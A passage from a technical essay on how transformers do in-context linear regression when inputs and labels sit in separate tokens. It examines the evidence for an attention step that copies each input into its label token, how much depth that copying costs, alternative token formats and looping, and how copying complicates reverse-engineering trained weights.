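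The data can also make learning happen in stages. Mainali (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, derives the training dynamics of a simplified linear transformer on regression and finds that the input covariance sets separate timescales for learning. This effect is unlikely to explain the delay in von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer model, because their usual inputs vary equally in every direction.

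Models may also be slow to learn what the inputs represent. In *Breaking through the Learning Plateaus of In-context Learning in Transformer*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied contexts of images and labels in which the label depended on one hidden property, such as an object's colour or shape. They trained probes to read these properties from the network's activations. Learning plateaus lasted longer when the probes did badly, and methods that improved the representation of the images shortened the plateaus. Fu and colleagues did not measure copying between images and labels. Their explanation probably matters less for linear regression, where the inputs are plain vectors.

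In some tasks, pairing appears only after the model has learned simpler strategies. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes two-layer models that develop several circuits in turn as they learn to infer a task from examples. An early circuit relies on the labels in the context and the current token. Attention within each example appears later, in the first layer. In a version with MLPs, this attention pattern was visible at 400,000 steps, and the final circuit was the same whether the loss covered every label or only the last.

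The early circuit can lower the loss because labels alone carry some information about the task. In linear regression with weights distributed symmetrically around zero, labels without their inputs cannot predict even the sign of the answer, so the model has no such intermediate strategy to learn before pairing develops.

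## Finding the copying step in deeper trained models

The evidence for copying comes mostly from models with one or two attention layers. Guo and colleagues looked for it in 12-layer models of the size that Garg and colleagues had used. They found a processed version of each input first in the input's own token and, in later layers, in the token for its label, which is the order their construction predicts. Their probes show where this information is, but not whether the model uses it. No published experiment seems to have removed the copying step from such a model and measured the effect on its predictions.

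### Regression on a hidden representation

In this task the label is linear in a fixed nonlinear transformation of the input, which Guo and colleagues call the representation:

$$y_i = w \cdot \Phi(x_i) + \sigma z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is standard normal noise. The function $\Phi$ is a small neural network with random weights. Each of its layers multiplies by a matrix and shrinks negative entries to a hundredth of their size, and the final output is scaled to length one. For example, with a single layer and the identity as its matrix, $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$, while $(3, -4)$ becomes about $(1, -0.013)$. $\Phi$ stays the same for every sequence a model sees, so the model can learn it in its weights. It still has to infer $w$ from the context.

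The models had 8 heads per layer, a width of 256 and a causal mask. Each sequence held 41 pairs, with each 20-dimensional input and its label in separate tokens. Training ran for 300,000 steps with 64 new sequences per step. Guo and colleagues varied the depth of $\Phi$ from one to four layers, its output dimension from 5 to 80 and the noise level $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.5. The trained models consistently came close to the best possible predictor, which is ridge regression on the transformed pairs $(\Phi(x_i), y_i)$.

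This task is well suited to finding a copying step. A label token starts with only $y_i$ and its position, so any information about $\Phi(x_i)$ beyond what the label reveals must reach it through attention. The model has to compute $\Phi(x_i)$ before it can copy it, so the layer at which the representation appears in each token shows the order of these two steps.

### Probing input tokens and label tokens separately

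A linear probe is a linear regression from a layer's activations to some quantity of interest. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of the $i$-th label token after layer $\ell$, the probe for the representation is the matrix $A$ that minimises

$$\sum_{\text{sequences}}\; \sum_{i=1}^{41} \big\| A^\top h_i^{(\ell)} - \Phi(x_i) \big\|^2 .$$

Guo and colleagues fitted one such probe for the label tokens at each layer and another for the input tokens. They fitted each probe on 2,304 sequences, measured its error on another 256, and averaged over three repetitions. Each probe has 256 coefficients per output and is fitted to more than 94,000 tokens, so it can memorise little of the data. The same matrix must work at all 41 positions, so the probe succeeds only if the model stores the representation in much the same way at each of them.

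In input tokens, the probe error for $\Phi(x_i)$ fell through the lower layers and rose again through the upper ones. The representation appeared after layer 1, 3, 4 or 5, later for deeper versions of $\Phi$. In label tokens, it appeared after layer 5 or 6, with a higher error than in input tokens. Guo and colleagues interpret the higher error as a sign that the copying loses some information. A third probe, for the ridge regression prediction at input tokens, improved steadily from layer to layer.

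The clearest case is a model trained with a four-layer $\Phi$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. The representation was ready in the input tokens after layer 5 and appeared in the label tokens after layer 6, and the predictions began to improve at layer 7. Attention comes before the MLP within each layer, so if the MLP of layer 5 finished the representation, the attention in layer 6 was the first that could copy it.

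The other models match the construction less closely. In the construction, the copying layer comes directly after the representation is computed. In some of these models, the representation was ready after layer 1 or 3, but none is reported in the label tokens before layer 5. The exact delays are unclear because the plots for the two kinds of token show partly different models. A gap of several layers would mean that trained models copy later, or more gradually, than the construction does.

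The same probe results could also arise if attention moved the raw input $x_i$ into the label token early on and the MLPs then computed $\Phi(x_i)$ there. The MLPs apply the same weights to every token, so they can compute at label tokens whatever they learn to compute at input tokens. Either way the model pairs each input with its label, but in this case it would copy $x_i$ at an earlier layer instead of copying $\Phi(x_i)$ later. A probe for the raw input at label tokens would help to tell these cases apart, but the three probes do not include one.

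Guo and colleagues ran the same probes on a model with a two-layer $\Phi$ early in its training. At 2,000 steps, the probes could not yet recover the representation. At 5,000 steps, the lower and upper layers had begun to differ, and the pattern across layers was the same at 10,000. The probe errors fell along with the training loss, so these three snapshots provide no evidence that the model learns copying before regression.

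They also trained models on sequences that each used one of three representations. The error in label tokens again fell after the error in input tokens. In the lower layers, the probes recovered all three representations about equally well from both kinds of token. In the upper layers, when the noise was low, they best recovered the representation used to generate the labels. The model apparently moves all three representations into the label tokens before identifying which one applies.

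### Pasting new inputs onto the upper layers

If the lower layers prepare the data and the upper layers do the regression, the upper layers should also be able to solve ordinary linear problems on their own. Guo and colleagues tested this with a model that had computed the three-layer $\Phi$ in its input tokens by the end of layer 4. They kept only layers 5 to 12, froze them, and gave them problems in which the label was linear in the raw input. The frozen layers were trained on vectors in the form that layer 4 produces, so the researchers added a new embedding below them and trained only that.

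They tried three embeddings. The linear one multiplies $(x_i, 0)$ and $(0, y_i)$ by a trainable matrix, which leaves inputs and labels in separate tokens. The linear-copy one multiplies $(x_i, 0)$ and $(x_i, y_i)$ instead, so each label token already contains its input. The third is a complete one-layer transformer. For comparison, they trained a one-layer transformer with nothing above it.

| Model | Can the trained part move information between tokens? | Error on linear problems |
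|---|---|---|
| Linear embedding and frozen layers | No | Well short of optimal, but better than predicting zero |
| Linear-copy embedding and frozen layers | No | Slightly lower than with the linear embedding |
| One-layer transformer and frozen layers | Yes | Nearly optimal |
| One-layer transformer alone | Yes | About 1.01 |

A model that always predicts zero gets an error of 1.01 if the noiseless labels have a variance of 1 and the noise adds $0.1^2$. The one-layer transformer therefore learned essentially nothing by itself, and comparing the last two rows shows that the frozen layers do most of the regression. The comparison does not show that they do the pairing, because the one-layer transformer's attention layer could copy each input into its label token and leave the rest to the layers above.

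The linear embedding is more informative about pairing. It processes each token separately, so the frozen layers receive inputs and labels that have not yet been combined. These layers still predict better than zero, which is impossible on this task without combining each label with its input in some form, so they must be able to do some pairing themselves. This agrees with the probe results, in which the representation appeared in label tokens only after layer 5 or 6, above the cut.

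The linear and linear-copy embeddings differ only in whether the pairing is already done. Doing it in advance helped only slightly, so a lack of pairing cannot be the main reason the linear embedding falls short of the one-layer transformer. One possible reason is that the two linear embeddings, as Guo and colleagues define them, contain no position codes, which the frozen layers may need. Another possible reason is that the linear embeddings have 5,376 trainable numbers, while a GPT-2 block of this width has roughly 790,000, so it can imitate the usual output of layer 4 much more closely.

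A further control, with the same embeddings under untrained upper layers, would show how much of the performance comes from what layers 5 to 12 learned and how much a trained embedding can get out of any deep network. The results were mostly the same in a second model with $\sigma = 0.5$.

### Two copying steps in a dynamical system

Guo and colleagues also trained transformers on sequences without separate labels, in which each state depends on the three states before it:

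$$x_{i+1} = W^\top \Phi(x_{i-2}, x_{i-1}, x_i) + \sigma z_i .$$

Each state has one token and serves as both an input and a label. $\Phi_i$ denotes the representation of the three states ending at $x_i$. Their construction for this task copies twice. It first copies $x_{i-2}$ and $x_{i-1}$ into the token for $x_i$, so that the token can compute $\Phi_i$. It then copies in $\Phi_{i-1}$, whose label is $x_i$.

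The probes found signs of both steps. In the main model, they recovered information from $x_{i-1}$ at layer 3 and, slightly less accurately, information from $x_{i-2}$ at layer 4. In a second model with a smaller representation, they recovered everything best after layer 4, so this order does not hold in general.

Guo and colleagues probed for the product of each earlier state with its block of the first matrix in $\Phi$, rather than for the state itself, because the model might copy a state and multiply it in one operation. In the main model this choice makes no difference, because the matrix is 80 by 60 with orthonormal columns, so a linear probe that recovers the product can also recover the state. The result shows that the model has copied the earlier states, but not whether it has multiplied them.

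The evidence for the second copy is stronger because it includes a comparison. The probes recovered $\Phi_{i-1}$ from the token for $x_i$, but they did not recover $\Phi_{i-2}$ or older representations at all. Plain averaging of the earlier tokens cannot explain this, because it would have carried over the older representations too.

The probes could recover $\Phi_{i-1}$ partly because, after the first copy, the token already contains two of the three states that determine it, $x_{i-2}$ and $x_{i-1}$. But the token also contains one of the three states that determine $\Phi_{i-2}$, so if this overlap were the whole explanation, the probes should have recovered some of $\Phi_{i-2}$ as well.

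In the seven-layer softmax models of *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, how far back the first layer copied matched what each task required. When each state depended only on the one before, a linear probe on the first layer's output at token 50 recovered token 49 almost perfectly, and its error rose quickly for earlier tokens. When the model saw only part of each state and so needed a longer history, the probe also recovered tokens 46 to 48. First-layer attention, averaged over 2,048 sequences, went to the current token and the previous one.

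The researchers then replaced one softmax attention layer at a time with a linear one trained to reproduce its outputs. When the inputs had enough dimensions, replacing the first layer raised the loss, but replacing any later layer made little difference. So these models depend on something in the first layer that linear attention cannot reproduce, and a sharp copy is the obvious candidate. However, the replacement affects everything the layer does, not only the copying.

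The trained models were also tested on regression problems with inputs and labels in alternating tokens, a format absent from their training. As the number of examples grew, the error rose briefly and then fell, but it stayed higher than that of proper linear regression. The models had learned to join every token to the one before it, which in a regression sequence also creates false pairs by joining each label to the next input. Least squares on all the neighbouring pairs, true and false, produced a similar error curve with the same early rise. This is indirect evidence that the later layers use the joined tokens, since the models make the kind of mistakes that false pairs would cause.

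### Probing for the product of inputs and labels

Akyürek and colleagues had earlier probed a model trained on plain interleaved regression with four-dimensional inputs. They looked for the least-squares weight vector and the cross term $\sum_i y_i x_i$, two quantities that a regression method would compute before making its prediction, but not for copied inputs. They trained a separate probe for each number of examples $n$. Each probe averages the tokens' vectors, using a learned weight for each token, and passes the result through a linear map or a small MLP.

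Neither the cross term nor the weight vector was recoverable at the input layer, but the cross term became recoverable around layer 7 and the weight vector around layer 12. With up to four examples, the probe read both mainly from the latest label token, and with more than four, it read them about equally from the label tokens after the fourth. A forward copy would put the complete pairs at these tokens.

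The MLP probes did better than the linear ones, which makes the result harder to interpret, because an MLP can do some of the computation itself. After one example, it could multiply $x_1$ by $y_1$ if its input contained both. This is less of a concern with many examples, because the probe averages the tokens before applying the MLP, and the average input and average label don't determine the sum of the products $x_i y_i$. Unless some tokens store many pairs separately, the network must have formed the products already. Pairing in this model therefore probably happens by about layer 7, but these probes don't show how much earlier.

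Akyürek and colleagues included a control that Guo and colleagues' study lacks. They trained a transformer on labels from a single fixed weight vector, so it did not need the examples in its context. Probes recovered the cross term much less well from this model than from the one that had to learn from its context, as one would expect if the second model used the cross term.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) trains a new output map for each layer of a GPT-2 model, using Garg and colleagues' format, to track how the predictions change from layer to layer. These predictions depend on both pairing and regression, so they cannot show when pairing alone takes place.

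### Whether later layers use the copy

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that more convincing evidence may require causal interventions, in which researchers change a model's activations and observe the effect on its output. Their pasting experiment provides some of this evidence, but it replaces the whole lower half of the network, so it does not isolate the copying step.

The concern is a practical one, as Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, showed with a task from arithmetic. They trained 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The digit at position $D$ is

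$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B ,$$

so for $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$ the answer is 15. The models were right 99.83 percent of the time on new combinations of $N$ and $B$. A linear probe recovered the quotient $N/B^D$ from the token that holds $D$, explaining 96 percent of its variance. It would have been natural to conclude that this token computes the quotient and passes it on to the output.

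To check, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the output tokens read from that token with those from a different problem. When the other problem differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, the answer never changed, although the quotient depends on both. When it differed only in $D$, the models gave the other problem's answer 99.84 percent of the time. So although the token contained the quotient, the output tokens used only its information about $D$.

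The same could be true of the representation in Guo and colleagues' label tokens. Their models must combine inputs and labels somewhere, but they need not do so at the label tokens. A later token could collect $\Phi(x_i)$ from the input token and $y_i$ from the label token, and the copy at the label token could be a by-product.

Darade and Thorat also found that probes recovered some of the intermediate quantities from untrained networks nearly as well as from trained ones. Guo and colleagues used a probe on the raw input $x_i$ as the baseline for both kinds of token. This baseline measures how much of $\Phi$ is linear in the input, but not how much information random attention would carry into a label token. An untrained network with the same architecture would be a better baseline for copying.

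Attention maps also don't show how much a head affects the predictions. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions for small data tables from examples in its context. Two heads in the first layer had similarly concentrated attention, but removing one changed the predictions about five times as much as removing any other head in the network, while removing the second had almost no effect. A head that attends from each label to its input, such as the one Hoogland and colleagues observed in a two-layer regression model, could have a large effect on the predictions or almost none.

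Not every probe result is misleading, however. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used the directions its probes found to alter the activations of a model that predicts placements on a board. This changed the model's first choice in at least 95 percent of cases at every layer. One could do the same with the probe for $\Phi(x_i)$ at label tokens and check whether the predictions change as they would under regression on the altered inputs.

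Studies of language models have tested copying more directly. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines how Gemma-2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, continues a list of sums whose answers are all one too high. When the researchers removed the heads that attend to the previous token, the model returned almost completely to ordinary addition. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaces what a head reads at its source position and checks whether the output follows the replacement. This finer test distinguishes a head that copies a name from one that only detects that the name has occurred before. In the same study, removing a direction that a linear probe had linked to repetition worsened the behaviour the direction was supposed to explain, instead of improving it.

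For regression, a replacement test has a precise expected result. In the running example, suppose a head copies $x_1 = (1, 0)$ into the token for $y_1 = 2$. One could replace only that copy with $(-1, 0)$, leaving the input token itself unchanged. If the later layers do regression on the copied pairs, they now fit the weights $(-2, -1)$ instead of $(2, -1)$, and the prediction for the query $(1, 1)$ changes from $1$ to $-3$. If they do not use the copy, the prediction stays at $1$. A value in between would suggest that the model pairs the tokens in more than one way.

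The closest published interventions leave this question open. *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?* (2024) removes heads from models trained on sparse linear regression. It keeps every head in the first layer and only the most important one in each later layer, so the experiment does not test what the first layer contributes. The paper's theoretical construction also uses merged tokens, which need no copying.

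*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) applies edge pruning to a GPT-2-style model that predicts interleaved time series. Edge pruning searches for a circuit, a small set of connections between a model's components that is enough to perform a given task. The paper adapts the method to models trained on squared error and finds that the circuits for two consecutive predictions share no connections. Models of interleaved regression are also trained on squared error, so the same method could show whether they need the connections from each input to its label.

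## How much depth the copying step uses

By the simplest count, copying uses one layer that could otherwise perform a step of gradient descent. That layer is half the depth of a two-layer model but a small part of a 12-layer one. Copying can take away less than a full step, because some of the regression uses only the inputs and can start during the copying.

### One gradient step fewer

If each linear attention layer takes one gradient step, $K$ layers on merged tokens take $K$ steps. If the first layer only copies interleaved tokens, $K-1$ steps remain.

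How much a gradient step reduces the error depends on the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends along a given direction in weight space. A step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining weight error along a direction with curvature $c$ by $1 - \eta c$. Suppose a problem has two directions, with curvatures 1 and 0.25. The best fixed step size is 1.6, which gives the factors $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$ and $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. Each step then multiplies the squared error by 0.36, so losing one step leaves it $1/0.36$, or about 2.8, times as large.

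That ratio is the same at every depth, but random data behave differently because some directions are almost flat. When the inputs are normally distributed, there are as many examples as dimensions, and each step has its own best size, $K$ steps leave $1/(K+1)$ of the squared error of always predicting zero, in the limit of many dimensions. The table shows the remaining share in both cases.

| Layers | Curvatures 1 and 0.25, merged | Same, one layer copies | Random inputs, merged | Same, one layer copies |
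|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.360 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 12 | 0.0000047 | 0.000013 | 0.077 | 0.083 |

On random inputs, losing one gradient step to copying raises the error by 50 percent in a two-layer model and by 8 percent in a 12-layer one. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on separate tokens, and its loss matched that of one gradient step, which is consistent with one layer being used for copying.

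However, a layer can reduce the error more than a plain gradient descent step does. Their five-layer model on merged tokens reached a loss close to zero, whereas five plain steps would leave about a sixth of the error. To reproduce this result with GD++, they had to tune a learning rate and an input transformation for each layer. Using one such layer for copying could therefore increase the error more than the table suggests.

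### Copying and regressing in the same layer

All the heads in a layer read the tokens as they were before that layer. A regression head therefore can't use a copying head's output to compute the products $y_i (x_i \cdot x_q)$ until the next layer.

But gradient descent also uses products of inputs with other inputs, which are available from the start. Let $b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$ and $C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. Two steps from $w = 0$, with sizes $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, lead to

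$$w_2 = (\eta_1 + \eta_2)\, b - \eta_1 \eta_2\, C b ,$$

and the prediction for the query is

$$w_2 \cdot x_q = (\eta_1 + \eta_2)\; b \cdot (x_q - \gamma\, C x_q), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\eta_1 \eta_2}{\eta_1 + \eta_2} .$$

The expression in brackets contains no labels. In the first layer, one head can copy each input into its label token while a second head changes the query from $x_q$ to $x_q - \gamma\, C x_q$. The second layer then needs only one ordinary regression step to give exactly the prediction of two. With both step sizes at 1.6, $\gamma$ is 0.8. In the example above, the resulting weights are 64 percent of the true ones in both directions, which leaves $0.36^2 = 0.13$ of the squared error, just as with merged tokens. (The second head must leave the query token out of its sum, as in a merged stack.)

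Two interleaved layers can therefore match two plain gradient steps, but they need an extra head. Merged tokens still have an advantage, because a merged model can both transform its inputs and use the labels in the first layer.

Von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer model did not reach this level. Its first layer used softmax, which does not compute $C x_q$ exactly, and training might not produce the combination even with linear heads. Xing and colleagues' two-layer models with position codes probably did better than one step on exact pairs, so the limit of $K-1$ steps does not seem to hold for trained models in general. But those models may have had MLPs, which complicates the comparison.

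Copying also leaves the MLP in its layer free for other computation. In Guo and colleagues' construction for dynamical systems, the MLP in the first copying layer already starts computing the representation from the copied states.

### Depth that suffices and depth that is necessary

Theorem 1 of Guo and colleagues gives a layer count for interleaved regression on a hidden representation $\Phi$, itself a network of $L$ layers. The first $L+2$ transformer layers compute $\Phi(x_i)$ at each input token and copy it into the label token. The number of layers after that is of order

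$$\kappa \log \frac{B_\Phi B_w}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \kappa = 1 + \frac{B_\Phi^2}{\lambda} .$$

Here $B_\Phi$ bounds the length of the representation, $B_w$ bounds the fitted weights, $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest allowed difference from the ridge prediction. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is at most $\kappa$.

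Of the first $L+2$ layers, one copies and $L+1$ compute $\Phi$. The computation takes one more layer than $\Phi$ has because each step uses an MLP followed by attention, while a transformer layer applies attention first. This leaves the attention in the first layer unused. It could copy the raw inputs into the label tokens, and the later layers could compute $\Phi$ in both tokens at once. That would save the separate copying layer, so even in this setting the theorem does not show that copying needs its own layer.

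The regression part of the count is much larger. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, $\Phi(x_i)$ has length one, and they give 0.01 as the best $\lambda$ for noise of 0.1, so $\kappa$ is 101. With $B_w = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the convergence rate in their proof gives about 800 gradient steps. Their loss averages over the examples, so the best $\lambda$ is actually smaller and the bound larger. Since their trained 12-layer models came close to the optimal error, the 800 layers that are sufficient for this method are clearly far more than necessary.

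A faster method lowers the bound. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* gives a construction for iterative Newton, which approximates the inverse of $A = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ by repeating

$$M \leftarrow 2M - M A M .$$

Each iteration squares the remaining error $I - AM$. The construction needs $k + 8$ layers for $k$ iterations: three to set up $M$, one per iteration, and five to produce the prediction. With a condition number of 101 and similar accuracy, about 16 iterations are enough, or 24 layers in total.

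In this construction the pairing comes near the end. The label tokens stay unchanged while the input tokens go through all the Newton iterations. Only then does a layer copy $M x_i$ into the token for $y_i$, where the next layer multiplies the two. The remaining three layers add up the products, move the sum to the query token and multiply it by the query. (For the copying to take one layer, as the proof assumes, it needs Guo and colleagues' copying head instead of the "mov" operation that the proof cites.)

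*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024) gives lower bounds on the depth a model needs. If the model must handle every problem up to a given condition number, the required depth grows as the logarithm of that number, and Newton's method achieves this rate. With a restricted form of attention, the lower bound grows as the square root of the condition number, while the known construction needs depth proportional to the number itself. All these bounds leave out constant factors, so we can't tell from them whether pairing adds a layer. The algebra establishes only that two linear attention layers can do the regression on interleaved tokens and one cannot.

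### The slow start of a 12-layer model

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates* fits a linear output map to each layer of a trained 12-layer model to show how much the layers contribute. The model followed Garg and colleagues' setup, with eight heads per layer.

With more examples than dimensions, the predictions improved fastest from layer 3 to layer 8. The researchers compared each layer's errors with those of Newton's method and found that layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 were most similar to 2, 8, 14 and 20 iterations, an increase of three iterations per layer. The later layers' predictions were already close to least squares and improved little. BFGS, another fast method, followed a similar pattern, and the researchers do not claim that the model runs Newton's method in particular.

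Layers 1 and 2 gave essentially no useful prediction. The researchers computed the weight vector implied by each layer's predictions and compared it with the one from Newton's method. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, was below 0.01 at the first two layers and 0.87 at layer 3. The errors of the first two layers had a similarity of 0.95 with those of one gradient step, but this does not indicate that a regression step had taken place. A model that predicts about zero makes errors close to $-y_i$, and one small gradient step does not change these errors much.

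Copying would explain part of this delay. If layer 1 paired the tokens and layer 2 took the first regression step, a prediction could appear after layer 2. The prediction appeared after layer 3, so under this explanation either the pairing took two layers or something else took up the extra one.

Other explanations also fit. The early layers may work on the inputs alone, as in the Newton construction, where no prediction would be readable until the end. They may first have to separate inputs from labels, which share a coordinate in this format. The query token could also hold the right weight vector at some layer but not yet its product with the query, which a linear output map can't compute. Finally, the training loss applied only to the last layer, so the model wasn't directly trained to make good predictions at earlier layers.

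A model with one head per layer also made no useful predictions at layers 1 and 2, and its similarity at layer 3 was only 0.59. Using fewer heads slowed the improvement but didn't delay its start. In another experiment, a small neural network with tanh units generated the labels, and predictions improved little over the first five layers. The tokens had the same format, so if pairing took the same number of layers in both tasks, most of that delay came from other computation.

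A direct test would train the same 12-layer architecture on merged and on interleaved tokens, with the loss only at the query in both cases, and compare the readouts. If copying causes the slow start, the merged model should begin to improve at an earlier layer. The published readouts do not include this comparison, but they suggest that any layers used for copying add little to the final error, because the last three or four layers had little left to improve.

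### Twice as many tokens

Separate tokens also lengthen the sequence from $N+1$ tokens to $2N+1$, or from 41 to 81 with 40 examples. The MLPs do about twice as much computation, and attention without a mask computes $81^2 = 6{,}561$ scores per head instead of $41^2 = 1{,}681$, almost four times as many.

However, interleaving takes less compute when training on every context length. To match the 41 predictions from one interleaved sequence, the merged format needs 41 sequences, with 861 tokens and 23,821 scores in total.

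The additional tokens also affect the step size in Guo and colleagues' construction. At the $i$-th input, their attention divides by all $2i-1$ tokens in view, but only $i-1$ complete pairs contribute. The effective step size is therefore

$$\eta_i = \frac{i-1}{2i-1}\,\eta ,$$

which rises from a third of $\eta$ with one example towards half of it with many. Doubling $\eta$ makes up for most of the loss, and only short contexts still take noticeably smaller steps.

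### Supplying the pairs in advance

Merged tokens avoid the copying layer but allow only one prediction per sequence. The "linear-copy" embedding from Guo and colleagues' pasting experiment adds $x_i$ to each label token. It still allows a prediction at every input, because the input tokens don't contain their own labels, and the sequence stays at its full length.

Shifting the labels by one place shortens the sequence to $N+1$ tokens, each holding the new input and the previous label, $(x_i, y_{i-1})$. This allows a valid prediction at every token, but each label now sits beside the wrong input, so an attention layer would still have to fetch $x_{i-1}$ from the previous token.

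Adding the previous input removes that need. A token that holds $(x_{i-1}, y_{i-1}, x_i)$ contains one complete pair and the next query. A causal linear attention layer can take its keys from $x_{i-1}$, its values from $y_{i-1}$ and its query vectors from $x_i$, and so take a gradient step at every position at once. Each token needs $d$ more coordinates to hold the extra input.

A short convolution can build the pairs from ordinary interleaved tokens. It replaces each token with a fixed weighted sum of itself and its nearest predecessors, for example

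$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + B\, e_{t-1} ,$$

where $B$ keeps the input coordinates and sets the label coordinate to zero. The result is the same as that of the forward copy, without attention scores or position codes.

The convolution works only if every label follows its input at the same distance. All these designs have the pairing of tokens built in, whereas an attention layer can learn which tokens belong together and can match them even when the distance between them varies.

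### Reusing one layer

A looped transformer applies the same layer or small group of layers several times. This saves parameters but not computation, since each pass takes as long as a separate layer would. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a looped model matched a standard 12-layer transformer on in-context linear regression with a twelfth of the parameters.

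Repeated gradient steps suit looping because every step applies the same rule. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear layer to run twice on merged tokens, and it did better than two plain gradient steps. *Context Collapse* summarises a proof that a trained looped block carries out one preconditioned gradient step per loop. The preconditioner is a matrix that rescales the gradient, and here it is close to the inverse of the input covariance. In the experiments of *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024), the inputs varied equally in every direction, and the learned matrix approached the identity, as this theory predicts. Training with one loop did not converge in that setup.

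When input and label tokens are interleaved, a single looped linear layer with three heads can do both the copying and the regression. One head copies $x_i$ into a separate block of the label token, and another subtracts whatever that block already contains, so the copy does not grow with each pass. The third head takes a gradient step for the regression, using the copied block for its keys. That block is empty on the first pass, so the third head adds nothing until the second. With $L$ loops the model therefore takes $L-1$ gradient steps, and pairing uses one pass and two heads but no additional stored layer.

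Training might find a different division of labour. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) examines looped models that follow a path through a graph by repeating a two-layer block. In one model, some trajectories advanced about one node per loop and others about two. In a model trained with fewer loops than steps in the path, the speed varied from loop to loop. The same weights can therefore do different amounts of work on different passes, although this task did not require a change from copying to regression.

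The designer can also make the passes different on purpose. *On the Role of Depth and Looping* describes a looped Newton construction with eight ordinary attention layers in addition to the loop, and the pairing could happen in one of those. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) proposes small trainable corrections to the shared weights, separate for each loop. These could let the first loop specialise in copying with far fewer parameters than a full layer would need.

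## What the copying step does to reverse-engineering

Reverse-engineering a trained model means using its weights and activations to work out what it computes. Researchers have done this down to individual weights for one layer of linear attention on merged tokens. Interleaved tokens make it much harder, because the regression layers then operate on vectors produced by an earlier layer, and the form of those vectors is learned during training.

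### Matching weights with merged tokens

Von Oswald and colleagues compared their trained one-layer model with the gradient-descent construction on 10,000 new tasks, looking at the predictions and the weight vectors behind them. They also compared the layers' weights, because two models can agree on predictions and weight vectors and still reach their answers differently.

The four matrices of the layer are not directly comparable, since its output depends only on two products:

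$$W_{PV} = P\,W_V \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_{KQ} = W_K^\top W_Q .$$

The products still have an arbitrary scale. Linear attention multiplies scores by values, so multiplying $W_{KQ}$ by a number and dividing $W_{PV}$ by the same number doesn't change the output. To fix the scale, von Oswald and colleagues computed $\beta$, the mean of the diagonal of the trained $W_{KQ}$, then divided $W_{KQ}$ by $\beta$ and multiplied $W_{PV}$ by it. This correction let them average the trained and constructed weights without raising the loss.

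Without the correction, averaging the weights can change the predictions. Suppose the construction has ones on the diagonal of $W_{KQ}$ for the input coordinates, while the trained layer has fours there and a $W_{PV}$ a quarter as large. The two layers make identical predictions, but averaging their uncorrected weights gives factors of 2.5 for $W_{KQ}$ and 0.625 for $W_{PV}$. The product is 1.56, so the averaged layer's predictions are 56 percent too large.

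Depth complicates the comparison even with merged tokens. When one layer was applied twice, its weights could still be averaged with those of GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs. A model with five separate layers made almost the same predictions as GD++, but averaging its weights with those of GD++ raised the loss for most seeds. The scale in one layer affects the next. If the first layer doubles every input, the dot products quadruple, so the second layer needs a $W_{KQ}$ a quarter as large.

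*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* went further with linear models of up to six layers, again using tokens that already held the pairs. The trained weights were so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 in each head, and averaging the compressed weights with the trained ones barely hurt performance. But the resulting formula was hard to interpret as an algorithm, so the researchers turned to probes. For models that had to pair the tokens themselves, they used probes, attention scores and prediction errors, and did not match weights.

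### The same predictions from different weights

In the one-layer merged model, the data fix the coordinates in which the layer reads each input. After a copying layer, they no longer do. Suppose this layer writes $Rx_i$ into an empty block of the label token, where $R$ is any invertible matrix, and the second layer multiplies the query by a matrix $M$ before comparing the two. The score is

$$(Rx_i)\cdot(Mx_q) = x_i^\top R^\top M\, x_q ,$$

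which equals $x_i \cdot x_q$ whenever $R^\top M = I$. In the simplest model, $R$ and $M$ are both the identity. In another, both are a quarter turn:

$$R = M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the running example, the second model stores the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ as $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, and turns the query $(1,1)$ into $(-1,1)$. Both scores are still 1, so with the labels $2$ and $-1$ the prediction is again 1. The two models make the same prediction on every context, although their second-layer weights have no nonzero entry in common.

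The correction for scale fails here because it would divide by the mean of the diagonal of the second model's $M$, which is zero. Averaging the two models' weights, layer by layer, halves every score and gives a prediction of 0.5. The models do share the product $R^\top M$, which combines weights from both layers. Recognising the gradient step therefore requires knowing how the copying layer wrote the inputs.

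An MLP between the layers does not determine the basis, because its matrices can compensate for a rotation. Layer normalisation, which standardises each token's vector before it enters a layer, rules out some changes of basis but still allows many rotations.

*Seeing is Believing* (2023) applied brain-inspired modular training, which penalises long connections between neurons, to a two-layer transformer that did in-context regression. Several neurons near the output tracked the regression weight, but none was enough to determine it alone, and the encoding was nonlinear. Such a penalty may make a network easier to interpret, but it does not guarantee that each quantity is encoded in a single neuron.

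### Softmax, blurred copies and layer counts

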